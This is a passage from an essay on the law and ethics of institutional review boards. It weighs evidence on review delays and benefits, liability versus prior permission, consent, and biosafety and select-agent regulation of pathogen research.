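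Honeycutt and Weiss reasonably call this evidence tentative, because the proposals were hypothetical, the experiment covered a single topic, and nobody knows whether boards would respond the same way today. But it is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints, because the experimenters held the treatment of the subjects constant. If a court found that a board at a state university had acted this way on a real proposal, the board could not successfully defend its decision by arguing that boards merely regulate conduct.

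*The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, by Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus, Ceci and colleagues (1993), reports another finding from the 1985 work. One university would often approve a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or refused the same proposal. The paper suggests that a board's membership may partly explain such differences. In a 1991 survey, psychologists who gave more weight to the costs of a hypothetical study than to its benefits tended to be women, to have earned their doctorates recently and to work in counseling or other services. Those who gave more weight to the benefits tended to be men who had trained in basic research.

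### Lives lost to delay

The burdens described so far fall mainly on researchers. Critics argue that review harms patients more, because they may die waiting for a treatment while a board considers the study that would have shown that it works. The example they cite most often is a checklist for hospital doctors.

Peter Pronovost, a critical care specialist at Johns Hopkins, worked with more than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan to reduce infections from tubes inserted into large veins. The project used a checklist of five steps for doctors: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic, using sterile drapes and gowns, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing tubes patients no longer needed. In 2006 his team reported that the median infection rate had fallen from 2.7 per thousand days of tube use to zero within three months.

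Hopkins had treated the project as exempt from review. After a complaint, the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule decided in 2007 that the project was research on human subjects, because the team was collecting data to learn whether the checklist worked. It therefore needed a board's approval, as well as consent or a waiver. Hopkins stopped the data collection, and plans to extend the program to other states stalled. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. In February 2008 the office announced that the Michigan hospitals could continue, because they were now using the checklist only to improve care. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

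Hospitals had never needed federal permission to make their doctors wash their hands. The team needed it because they wanted to find out whether the instructions saved lives. The case therefore supports Hamburger's complaint about a rule triggered by the pursuit of knowledge, even though it did not involve speech in the ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence of how many deaths review boards cause, because the interruption lasted a few months, hospitals remained free to adopt the checklist on their own, and nobody has established how many infections resulted.

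In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a method for estimating deaths caused by review delays. They would estimate how many lives a treatment saves each year, once a trial had proved it effective, and multiply that number by the time review had added. If a new heart drug saves 4,000 people a year and review delayed its trial by three months, about 1,000 people would have died because of the delay. A board could hardly prevent that many deaths among the trial's own volunteers, because trials seldom put so many people at risk of dying.

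The calculation depends on some generous assumptions. Doctors often take years to adopt a treatment after a trial, so starting the trial three months later may not mean saving patients three months later. Researchers may also use the waiting time to hire staff or raise money. The method also starts with treatments that worked. Some drugs turn out to be useless or deadly, and a board that delays or improves trials of those drugs may save lives. A fair estimate would have to include both kinds of trial and subtract the deaths that boards prevent, which nobody has counted. The method does show why small delays matter when a disease kills many people.

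According to Hyman, boards might accept such losses because, like a licenser of books, they risk blame for a harmful approval but seldom for a harmful refusal. They seldom face blame for refusals because the patients who die as a result will probably never know that the study existed. Hyman gives an example from the FDA, where Henry Miller's team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

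Rosnow and colleagues want boards to consider the ethical harm of deciding not to do a study. They point to the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, which involved almost two million children. The organizers gave some children a placebo, which left them unprotected, because there was no other scientifically acceptable way to learn whether the vaccine worked. A board that considered only the children in the placebo group might have rejected the trial.

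### Why nobody has measured the benefit

Hyman wrote in 2007 that "there is no empirical evidence that IRBs have any benefit whatsoever." In *Regulating Creativity*, published the same year, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no credible assessment of whether review protects people. Several of them had served on boards or worked for one, and they had seen members notice risks that researchers had overlooked. So boards do sometimes prevent harm, or at least reduce the chance of it, but nobody knows how often.

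The most direct test would compare similar studies with and without review. Hamburger notes that supporters of the boards showed little interest in such an experiment in the 1960s, when it was still possible, and that the rules now prevent it. Data from before the boards existed are poor, and even good data would be hard to interpret because researchers have since become more careful about consent and more afraid of lawsuits. Serious injuries are also rare, so an experiment would need a very large number of studies to detect a difference. Injuries that boards prevent by changing dangerous protocols also go unrecorded.

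Research on early cancer drug trials shows how hard it is to separate these causes. A 2004 study compared trials from 1991–94 with trials from 1999–2002 and found that a patient's odds of dying from the experimental treatment had fallen by more than 90 percent. The study listed closer supervision by boards among the possible reasons. But the drugs had also become much less toxic and supportive care had improved, and the study could not measure how much the boards had contributed.

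In a 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office found that federal officials checked whether boards followed the regulations but had not assessed how well boards protect people. Experts told the office that effectiveness is hard to define and measure, and it recommended that HHS bring together boards, researchers and others to look for ways to measure it. Nesom, Petrof and Moore, who surveyed 55 board directors for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, noted that there was little systematic research even on the boards' main attributes.

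Researchers could gather better evidence without leaving volunteers in dangerous trials unprotected. Independent experts could compare protocols from before and after review, without knowing which was which, and judge whether the board had made them safer. Universities could randomly assign low-risk studies to either a board or a short checklist, and count the complaints. They could also keep sending boards protocols with planted flaws.

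The gap in the evidence affects the constitutional argument, because the outcome may depend on which side has to supply the missing proof. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to children. The state had studies linking such games to aggression, but the Court found them inconclusive and held that under strict scrutiny the state bore the risk of uncertainty. The government would therefore struggle to defend the review of interviews if strict scrutiny applied to it. But a court that saw review of a drug trial as merely regulating conduct would probably accept the obvious danger of untested drugs as sufficient justification, without requiring proof that boards work.

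### Critics who would keep the boards

Morris, Jussim and two colleagues (2025) do not want to abolish review, but their paper *Science Is the Thing* is the fullest recent critique of it. They argue that boards entered an era of "Hyper-Protectionism" around 2020, in which the damage to science far outweighs the added protection. They blame an expanding idea of harm and universities that trust administrators more than faculty. They also cite interviews in which board members admitted weighing long-term social harms, contrary to the federal rules.

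Many of their examples come from their own work. Evan Morris, who studies the brain at Yale, once asked a board at Indiana University to let him be a subject in his own alcohol experiment so that his students could watch. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the plan only after the semester had ended. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to test whether a lightning strike had permanently changed the nerves of students hit while hiking. She never received approval, and the project ended. Lee Jussim of Rutgers and a collaborator were investigated three times in six months after someone complained about "biased" questions in their survey of academics' political views.

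Mason also works with a woman named Kim, who cannot feel touch or pain. Kim has a law degree, understands the research and wants to appear in publications under her own name. One board overruled both her and Mason and insisted on calling her "AA." Since the two of them agreed, the board was not protecting Kim from a researcher.

Such stories are limited evidence about boards in general, since the writers chose them to make a point. *Do IRBs Pass the Minimal Harm Test?* has the same limitation, as it describes selected cases in which boards delayed or blocked harmless studies. Morris and colleagues also praise Werner Forssmann, a German doctor who pushed a catheter into his own heart in 1929 and later won a Nobel Prize. He knew the risks, but he also survived, and fewer of the people who died taking such risks are remembered.

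Morris and colleagues' best statistical evidence concerns challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. More than 15,000 people took part in such trials between 1980 and 2021, with no recorded deaths and only a handful of medical emergencies. Morris and colleagues take this as a reason to trust informed volunteers. A defender of review boards could take the same record as a sign that careful review works, and the figures cannot show who is right.

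The Mudd Code is a set of ten proposed principles for review boards, named after the auditorium where they were first presented. Under the code, boards would finish each review quickly, with three weeks as a guide, record their meetings for the public and sign their comments. They would have to justify every demand by one of the Belmont Report's principles, and they could not reopen scientific questions that other experts had already reviewed. Each board would also include an advocate for the science. These changes would expose the kind of bias that Ceci found and make delays easier to measure. However, public recordings could make boards even more cautious, because members might fear blame for approving a dangerous study.

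### A defender's reading

Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed and recorded board meetings, thinks such stories give a distorted picture. She points out in *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (2007) that a board that runs well attracts no attention, so researchers hear mainly about the failures. She had quarreled with boards herself and thought many of the complaints were justified, but she also saw members stretch the rules to help a researcher they trusted, knowing that the government might reprimand them for it. She admits that the boards she studied in depth were among the better ones she had met, so her sample is biased in the opposite direction from the critics'.

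She also explains why boards disagree. The rules leave terms such as "risk" vague, so each board relies on its own past decisions, which she calls local precedents. A board can therefore be consistent from year to year and still differ from other boards. This helps explain the results at Green's 43 clinics, but it is no use to a researcher who has to satisfy every board, or to a court looking for a clear standard.

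Stark would rather change local practice than federal rules. Some universities recruited critics of their boards as members. One critic, a statistician called Ken, joined to correct the other members and persuaded them to stop demanding changes to research designs, but he came to think that he also had much to learn. Other universities let small committees within departments review low-risk studies, set term limits for board members, or invited researchers to the meetings where their work was discussed. Stark thought inviting researchers helped simply because talking is more efficient than exchanging memos.

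Stark's most important disagreement with the critics is over what boards are for. The critics count injuries and find few, but Stark argues from government archives that the lawyers who shaped the policy in the 1960s also wanted to protect people's right not to be studied, even by harmless methods. She therefore rejects the idea that social scientists were accidentally covered by rules meant for doctors. Schrag thinks officials gave the social sciences little thought, but he agrees that the officials were sincerely worried about privacy.

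If Stark is right, a low injury rate cannot show that review is unnecessary. The Zurich researchers wronged the people they deceived, whether or not anyone suffered afterward, and a survey of injuries would not have recorded that wrong. But this argument supports consent more directly than it supports boards. One of the lawyers Stark quotes told the Surgeon General that only the individual, "with all his ignorance, superstitions and foibles," could decide whether to take part. On that view, the decision about Kim's name was hers to make. A law could protect the same right by requiring researchers to ask their subjects for permission, without also requiring a committee's approval.

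## Permission beforehand or liability afterwards

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that researchers have a duty not to harm people, but they disagree about how the government may enforce it. The government can punish people who break it, make them compensate anyone they hurt, or require them to get permission first. As Hamburger pointed out in reply to the AAUP, the duty alone does not determine which of these methods to use. A driver has a duty not to hit pedestrians, and she must pass a test before she drives, but she does not need a committee's permission for each journey. A defender of review has to explain why punishment and compensation are not enough.

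### What critics would use instead

Hamburger would rely mainly on negligence law. A sociologist would then be in roughly the same position as a reporter. A physician studying her own patients would owe them more care, because she is also their doctor. The government could still refuse grants for risky studies and control researchers' access to prisons and military bases.

Hamburger compares research with surgery. Surgeons try new operations that are risky for their patients, and they decide for themselves whether to consult a colleague first. He says they tend to ask for a board's approval only when they expect to publish. The state licenses surgeons but not each operation, and patients can sue a surgeon who is careless. The comparison exposes an inconsistency, but a defender of review could resolve it by requiring approval for experimental surgery too.

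Lawsuits sometimes work where review has failed. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore tested cheaper ways of reducing lead paint hazards in rented houses, and measured the lead in the blood of young children who lived there. A Johns Hopkins board had approved the study. Two families sued, and in 2001 Maryland's highest court allowed their cases to go forward, ruling that researchers can owe their subjects a special duty of care. Hamburger resists extending that duty to researchers in general. He argues that if it covered distress and damage to reputation, it would be like requiring a journalist not to harm the people she investigates.

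Hamburger thinks the courts' reluctance to award damages for distress alone supports his case. If the law does not act after a question has upset someone, he argues, it has even less reason to act when the question only might. This is persuasive for embarrassment but less so for leaked secrets, which can get a person fired without his ever learning that the leak came from a study.

Dale Carpenter, a law professor who wrote for the same 2007 symposium as Epstein, proposed an alternative for the social sciences. *Reforming Institutional Review Boards*, a summary of his paper, proposes exempting interview-based research from approval and letting social scientists decide for themselves whether their other work is exempt. Boards would examine social research only after an ethical breach had caused some harm, and could then discipline the researcher. Carpenter also proposes milder changes that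 make sense only if boards keep some power to refuse studies. For example, each board would include a First Amendment expert and could block or alter a social science study only if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

Letting researchers judge their own exemptions would work somewhat like income tax, where people file their own returns and the government audits some of them. Audits can deter a researcher from lying about her study, but they do little about one who honestly misjudges a danger. For example, the researcher whose asthma study killed Ellen Roche had failed to find the old articles about lung damage, rather than hiding them.

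Carpenter and Hamburger also want to stop universities from keeping boards merely out of fear of lawsuits. If a university did not apply the Common Rule to research without federal funding, Carpenter would bar an injured person from using that as evidence. Hamburger suggests that courts might treat a professor's research as her own affair, much as they treat her service on a charity's board, so that the university would not have to pay for her carelessness. This would protect academic independence but weaken the remedy he relies on, because few professors and hardly any graduate students could pay for a serious injury.

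In his symposium paper, "Defanging IRBs: Replacing Coercion with Information," Epstein proposes making IRBs advisory. This would remove most of the constitutional problem, because a board that can only advise cannot censor anyone. But the Zurich committee could only advise, and the researchers went ahead without following all of its advice.

### When regulation works better than liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), set out the standard way to compare prior permission with later liability. It treats damages as an incentive to prevent accidents. This partly answers the common objection that money cannot bring back a dead volunteer, since the prospect of a lawsuit may make the researcher careful enough to prevent the death. Whether the incentive is strong enough depends on four conditions.

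The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. Someone who runs an experiment usually understands it better than an official does, and liability leaves her free to choose the cheapest precaution that works. Regulation has the advantage when the official knows more, perhaps because he has seen a hundred similar experiments.

The second condition is whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm. Someone with $1 million would lose the same $1 million whether she caused $1 million of damage or $1 billion, so liability gives her too little reason to prevent the larger harm.

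The third is the chance that nobody will sue. Victims may not know what made them ill, the illness may appear decades later, or each person's loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts hear only cases in which someone gets hurt and sues, while a regulator must spend money checking people who would never have hurt anyone.

Knowledge and administrative cost usually favor liability, while the other two conditions favor regulation. In a typical drug trial, the volunteer knows whom to sue and the sponsor can probably pay, so liability should work fairly well. It works less well if the drug slightly raises the risk of a common disease, because patients can't easily prove that the drug caused their illness.

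Invented figures can illustrate the problem of a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion plans an activity with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million would halve the risk. The table multiplies each loss by its probability, first for everyone affected and then for the firm alone.

| | Loss if disaster happens | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
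|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| The firm, through liability | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The precaution is worth $150 million more than it costs, but the firm would spend $100 million to reduce its own expected liability by $25 million. A firm that cares only about money will decline, even if it understands the risk perfectly and is certain that its victims would sue. It would need assets of at least $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself, or $400 billion if it also had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit.

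The government could require the firm to insure against the full $500 billion. A well-informed insurer would then charge at least $250 million less if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would take it. But insurers may be unable to cover a loss that large, and they would have to estimate the risk of an event that may never have happened.

The government could also order the firm to take the precaution and punish it for disobeying, whether or not anyone got hurt. Executives can go to prison even if their firm cannot pay its debts. Shavell's argument therefore supports safety regulation in general, of which licensing is only one kind. A fire code, for example, requires owners to install exits, and inspectors can fine those who don't. Prior permission is useful when projects need such different precautions that nobody can write a good rule in advance, or when an inspector would probably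 discover a violation too late.

Regulators also make mistakes, and an official who misjudged the firm's risk might demand a $400 million precaution that saves only $250 million. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both generally works best. Regulation can set a minimum standard even for people who could never pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives people with enough assets a reason to address dangers the regulator overlooked.

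Hoffman and Berg, law professors who have both served on review boards, also argue that in medical research a board cannot be the only protection for volunteers, and that lawsuits and government investigations can usefully supplement its work. A drug trial may therefore need both prior permission and liability, though ordinary liability may be enough for an interview study.

### When review is worth its cost

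Even where liability is too weak, review may cost more than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed project would do serious harm, *q* the share of harmful projects that reviewers catch, and *H* the size of the harm. Let *f* be the share of harmless projects that reviewers block, *B* the benefit of each, and *c* the cost of reviewing one proposal. Review is worth having if

*p·q·H* > (1 − *p*)*·f·B* + *c*

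The left side is the harm that review prevents, averaged over all proposals. The right side is the value of the good research that review blocks, plus the cost of running the review. A long delay counts as partial blocking because it destroys some of a project's value.

Two sets of invented figures show how much the answer can vary:

| | Interview study | Pathogen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
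| Share of harmful projects caught (*q*) | 50% | 30% |
| Size of the harm (*H*) | $20,000 | $100 billion |
| Share of harmless projects blocked (*f*) | 2% | 10% |
| Benefit of a harmless project (*B*) | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of one review (*c*) | $500 | $50,000 |
| **Harm prevented per proposal** | **$10** | **$3 million** |
| **Cost per proposal** | **about $900** | **about $1.05 million** |

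Reviewing the interview study costs about ninety times as much as it saves. Better reviewers would hardly help, because even a board that caught every harmful study would prevent only $20 of harm per proposal. Reviewing the pathogen experiment is worthwhile because the possible harm is so large, even though the reviewers are worse at spotting danger, block five times as many harmless projects and spend a hundred times as much on each proposal.

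The pathogen result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster, however. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, review would prevent only $300,000 of harm per proposal, less than it costs. The break-even point is about 1 in 29,000, and nobody can estimate such a small risk precisely by counting past accidents, so a laboratory and its critics could agree on the formula and still disagree about whether to require review.

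Even without review, researchers take some care, partly because they fear lawsuits, so *p* in the formula should include only the danger that remains. This lowers the value of review more for an ordinary drug trial than for an experiment whose worst outcome would bankrupt the laboratory.

The lost benefit may also be smaller than it looks. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, argues that delaying particular projects does not reduce the total amount of research scientists do. If a cancer researcher works on a second project while she waits, the loss is only the difference in value between the two. The article adds that some delays come from genuine ethical requirements, which would exist without any committee. These are fair corrections to estimates of deaths caused by delay, but the first is overstated, because the team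 that spent about 4,700 hours of staff time seeking approval from 43 boards could not spend those hours on research.

### Why reviewers are too cautious

A reviewer who wanted to do the most good would weigh harms and benefits equally, but Hyman observes that she risks blame mainly for what she approves. Suppose a trial has a 1 percent chance of killing a volunteer and a 10 percent chance of finding a treatment that would save 500 people. Approving it would, on average, save 50 lives and cause 0.01 deaths. Yet refusing it is safer for her, because no one can know which patients the treatment would have saved.

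Zywicki (2007), in *Institutional Review Boards as Academic Bureaucracies*, blames the boards' bureaucratic structure for the many poor decisions made by their smart and conscientious members. The boards' history suggests that penalties matter too. Crawford (2023), a critic of review and approval as a way to manage risk, recounts the physician Simon Whitney's view that the boards worked well for almost 25 years after 1974. That period ended at about the time federal officials began suspending research at universities whose boards they thought too lax. The boards were already committees with forms and procedures, but approving too much had become more dangerous for their universities. Whitney may be too generous to the early boards, though, since Ceci found signs of political bias in them in 1985.

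Lawsuits against boards could make members still more cautious. Hoffman and Berg warn that members, who are often unpaid, might refuse to serve, reject more studies, or hesitate to voice concerns in meetings for fear that a lawyer would later use their words against them. Hoffman and Berg would require people to bring complaints to HHS or the FDA before going to court. They would also protect members from damages if the members had followed the regulations and believed in good faith that their decision protected the volunteers. This would reduce the penalty for a mistaken approval without creating one for a mistaken refusal.

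Competition among ethics boards might make reviews faster and better. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants academic researchers to be able to choose among accredited boards, since university rules usually restrict them to their own institution's board. A slow board would then lose work to faster ones, and a board that saw hundreds of similar trials would get better at judging them. Researchers might also choose the most lenient board, so accreditors would have to check the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

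Some incentives push toward approval. Members of a university board may not want to obstruct colleagues, and independent boards depend on fees from the companies whose trials they review. The tendency toward excess caution may therefore be weak or absent on some boards. It also does less damage when the possible harm is enormous, because a mistaken approval could then be far worse than many mistaken refusals.

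### Consent and people who never gave it

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is among those who object to deciding these questions by adding up costs and benefits at all. According to MacKay's *Review of For the Common Good*, London thinks this method could justify imposing large risks on a few volunteers whenever enough future patients would benefit. London also doubts that anyone can compare gains and losses precisely across people with different plans for their lives. For example, a hand injury that ends a violinist's career might be only a nuisance to someone else.

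MacKay accepts much of this for individual studies but doubts that governments can set research policy without such comparisons. A government with limited money has to choose between studying malaria and studying a rare disease, and health economists already make rough comparisons by estimating how many years of healthy life a treatment adds. The formula is similarly useful for deciding which kinds of research to review, but it cannot settle what a researcher may do to one person for the sake of others.

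A board is paternalistic when it stops a competent adult from taking a risk she understands and wants to take, because it overrides her choice for her own good. Suppose a woman with a fatal disease wants to join a trial that has a 5 percent chance of killing her and a small chance of curing her. She may reasonably value that small chance more than the board does, and she can take other risks, such as climbing a dangerous mountain, without a committee's permission.

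Defenders of prior review reply that volunteers often misunderstand what they have agreed to. Patients may think that researchers chose an experimental treatment because it was best for them, when a computer assigned it at random. This is a good reason to check that the consent form is honest and clear, but a weaker reason to refuse a study to people who understand the form. A board could instead test volunteers' understanding with a few questions and let those who pass decide for themselves.

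Consent cannot justify imposing risks on people who were never asked. If a volunteer agrees to be infected with a contagious virus, her agreement does not cover the bus driver who later catches it from her. A laboratory also cannot ask everyone in its city, let alone the world, before starting an experiment that might cause an epidemic. A public body could decide on their behalf. This would not be paternalistic, because it would protect them from someone else's choice.

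This argument does not justify reviewing every risk to third parties. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians who have not agreed to them, and the law handles this with driving tests, traffic rules and liability. The case for requiring permission for a particular project is strong when the possible harm is very large and the people responsible could not pay for it. Hamburger can accept this, because he allows the government to license some dangerous conduct as long as the licensing does not single out researchers.

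Ethics boards are poorly designed to protect third parties. The Common Rule requires them to weigh risks to a study's subjects but does not give the same attention to risks to other people. The law therefore requires the most careful ethical review for subjects, who can often protect themselves by refusing to take part, and relies on other rules to address many dangers to third parties.

### London's case for public assurance

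In *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight*, London (2012) defends review without claiming that volunteers need protection from their own choices. The argument draws on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the cars left for sale get worse. Volunteers, similarly, can seldom tell a careful study from a reckless one. If they respond by avoiding all studies, careful researchers lose volunteers because of reckless ones.

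Volunteers can judge little about a trial for themselves. In London in 2006, six healthy men took an antibody called TGN1412 and became critically ill within a day. No consent form could have enabled them to judge the biology. Both the British drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, so prior review does not guarantee safety either.

In London's wider theory, as MacKay describes it, research is a cooperative project among free and equal people. Hospitals, schools and governments need knowledge to serve the public, so research is more than a private deal between a scientist and a volunteer. People who contribute as volunteers or taxpayers deserve some assurance that others are not exploiting them. The Living Library's summary of London's book, *For the Common Good*, describes research ethics as a way to solve coordination problems and make that assurance credible.

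Hamburger rejected a simpler version of this argument in 2004. Some commentators had said that boards give people, especially members of racial minorities, the confidence to take part in research. He doubted that licensing was the best way to build confidence. He added that if the actual harm done by research does not justify licensing, research's reputation for harm cannot justify licensing either.

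His first point is strong, because used-car buyers can pay a mechanic for an inspection, and the law need not ban the sale of uninspected cars. Universities could likewise offer voluntary certification and let people avoid studies that lack it. London would have to answer that distrust spreads. If an uncertified study kills someone, people may stop volunteering for certified ones too, so its researchers would damage the trust that all scientists depend on. This is plausible for medicine, where a scandal can frighten patients away from trials. It is much less plausible for interviews, because people talk to reporters, pollsters and market researchers every day without a board's assurance.

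London also quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary will. On this view, a volunteer should not have to depend on the researcher's good nature, even if the researcher is kind. The same principle protects researchers, because a scholar whose project depends on a board's unpredictable judgment, with no outside appeal, is also subject to another's arbitrary will. London's argument therefore supports review only if boards follow clear standards and do their job well enough to deserve the public's trust.

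### Dyck and Allen, and the replies

In *Is mandatory research ethics reviewing ethical?* (2013), Murray Dyck and Gary Allen criticised ethics committees using the standards that the committees apply to research. Committees in Australia, where Dyck and Allen worked, ask whether research has merit and integrity, respects people, is just and does good. Dyck and Allen argued that the committees themselves fail all of these tests. They thought mandatory review brought few benefits at a much greater, mostly hidden cost, and that researchers should take responsibility for the ethics of their own work. They allowed a possible exception for a small share of studies whose participants are so vulnerable that someone else may need to watch over them.

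Their method exposes hypocrisy if a committee demands evidence from researchers but has no evidence that its own demands help anyone. Still, a regulator does not have to meet every standard it applies to others. A tax inspector, for example, does not need a company's consent to examine its accounts, even though a researcher should get a volunteer's consent before experimenting on him.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed three replies in the same issue, after putting them online in 2012. David Hunter, in *How not to argue against mandatory ethics review*, took up four of their complaints: that review weakens researchers' own ethics, has little evidence behind it, delays valuable work and distorts research. He judged these arguments weak at best and partly in conflict with one another. The complaint about evidence, for instance, also applies to the alternative, because nobody has shown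 that a modern system of trusting researchers would protect people equally well.

Israel (2013), in *Rolling back the bureaucracies of ethics review*, was more sympathetic. He thought the criticisms were well founded, at least in some countries, and welcomed the wish to stop review from expanding. But he doubted that exempting the kinds of research on Dyck and Allen's list would improve the system.

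Michael Dunn, in *Getting the justification for research ethics review right*, said that Dyck and Allen had attacked the wrong justification for review, and offered what he considered the right one. His later paper with two colleagues, *In defence of governance* (Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan, 2017), defends the review of social research. It starts from the idea that people cannot flourish without inquiring into the world. They argue that research is inquiry that institutions have organized and given special authority, so it shapes policy and other people's lives. Society therefore has a stake in it, even when a study is harmless and privately funded.

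Sheehan and colleagues then argue that reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular study should go ahead. One person may stress the researcher's freedom, another the value of the findings and a third the risk to participants. Because no single consideration always outweighs the others, they want the decision made through a fair procedure, which they say must take place before the research begins.

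The last step does not follow. Reasonable people also disagree about whether an author should publish a cruel memoir, but a free society usually lets the author decide. To justify requiring permission, Sheehan and colleagues would have to show why the researcher should not have the final say when opinions differ. Serious danger to others would be a good reason, but they have already said that harm cannot justify review of social research in general.

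They face a similar difficulty over journalism. They imagine an anthropologist who attends antenatal classes to study how men experience them, and a journalist who attends them to write a newspaper article. They would review only the anthropologist's work as research, because he follows the methods of a discipline and his findings carry its authority. Yet a newspaper investigation can change policy faster than an anthropology paper. They concede that their argument leaves open whether journalism should have ethical oversight too. Hamburger would see that possibility as proof of the danger.

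Their account of a fair procedure is more useful. Committees would publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on considerations that fair-minded people could accept as relevant, and let researchers challenge a decision or bring new evidence. Someone would also have to enforce these rules. Familiar kinds of study could use a standard form focused on their usual problems, and a researcher with a sudden opportunity in a remote place could work under an experienced local deputy instead of waiting for the full committee. American boards fall well short of this, since the Common Rule does not require them to publish their reasons and gives researchers no appeal to an outside body.

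## Biosafety committees and research on dangerous pathogens

Research on dangerous pathogens mainly threatens third parties. In 2004 a graduate student caught SARS, a lung disease that killed about one patient in ten, at the Beijing virology institute where she was working. Her mother cared for her, caught the disease too, and died.

The United States tries to prevent such accidents in two main ways. Biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material under NIH guidelines. Separate federal rules control select agents, which are germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous.

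### One experiment before a biosafety committee

Suppose a microbiologist wants to make the bacterium that causes tuberculosis glow by adding a gene, so that she can see how quickly a new drug kills it. Under the NIH Guidelines (NIH, 2024), she first files a registration document with her university's biosafety committee. In it she states where the added DNA comes from, what it does, which organism will receive it and how she will contain that organism.

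She then looks up the organism's risk group. Group 1 agents do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious. Group 3 agents, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to treat or prevent. Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

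The risk group is a starting point for choosing one of four containment levels, which range from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite. Altering a group 3 organism usually requires level 3, which has restricted entry and inward airflow. The committee may want more protection if the new gene could make the organism more harmful, or if the work could release the organism into the air. The guidelines state that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process," so two committees could reasonably disagree, as ethics boards do.

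A microbiologist cannot begin an experiment until the biosafety committee approves both the risk assessment and the containment level. Under the guidelines, the experiment begins when the engineered molecules enter an organism, cell or virus. She can read, plan and argue about it without permission, whereas a sociologist may need approval before asking her first question.

A biosafety committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, while an ethics board needs only one such member. The two on the biosafety committee must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

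The level of review depends on the danger. Some work is exempt, and scientists can start some work with harmless microbes as soon as they register it. If a microbiologist wants to make a germ resistant to a drug in a way that could weaken doctors' control of the disease, the director of NIH must also approve the experiment. NIH first publishes the proposal and takes comments for at least 15 days.

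### A grant condition and a criminal law

The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding, but they also cover work that NIH doesn't pay for. *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of NIH's grants policy, applies them to all research with these molecules at any organization that receives NIH support for some of it. If a charity paid for the tuberculosis experiment, the microbiologist would still need approval. If she went ahead without it, NIH could cut off money for her colleagues' genetic research or require its own approval for all of their projects. A company that takes no NIH money can choose whether to follow the guidelines.

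HHS stopped pressing universities to apply the Common Rule to research it did not fund, but NIH still requires the universities it funds to follow its genetic engineering rules even in research it does not fund. The Supreme Court struck down a condition on AIDS funding that also reached outside the funded program, but that condition controlled what groups said. If altering a bacterium is conduct rather than speech, Congress could probably regulate it directly, and a funding condition that does the same is much easier to defend.

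The select-agent rules apply regardless of funding. Congress strengthened them in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must generally register, and the government screens the people who will have access to it. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted experiments*, an "individual or entity" also needs the HHS Secretary's approval to give a select agent certain kinds of drug resistance, make genes for extremely lethal toxins, or combine particular parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The applicant submits a written request and receives a written decision, but the section sets no deadline for that decision. This is licensing in the full sense, and criminal law backs the wider system.

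### Asilomar and Cambridge

Scientists started biosafety review themselves. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, with lawyers and reporters present. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the risk, and NIH based its first guidelines, issued in June 1976, on that idea. The pause itself raised no First Amendment problem, because no government had compelled it.

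Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky genetic experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which it later extended. It also appointed eight residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the question. They included a nun who worked at a hospital, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. In January 1977 the group recommended letting the research proceed with precautions beyond those NIH required, and in February the council put this approach into a city ordinance.

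Supporters of the laboratory warned that the city was threatening free inquiry. The universities complied, so no court considered the charge, but it was fairly weak because Cambridge regulated a laboratory technique and left everyone free to teach, write and argue about genetics. The city was mainly concerned about what might escape. Some critics of the research elsewhere, including the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, also worried about what people would do with the knowledge. A ban based on that worry would have been harder to defend under Ram's test, which depends on whether the government is trying to suppress knowledge.

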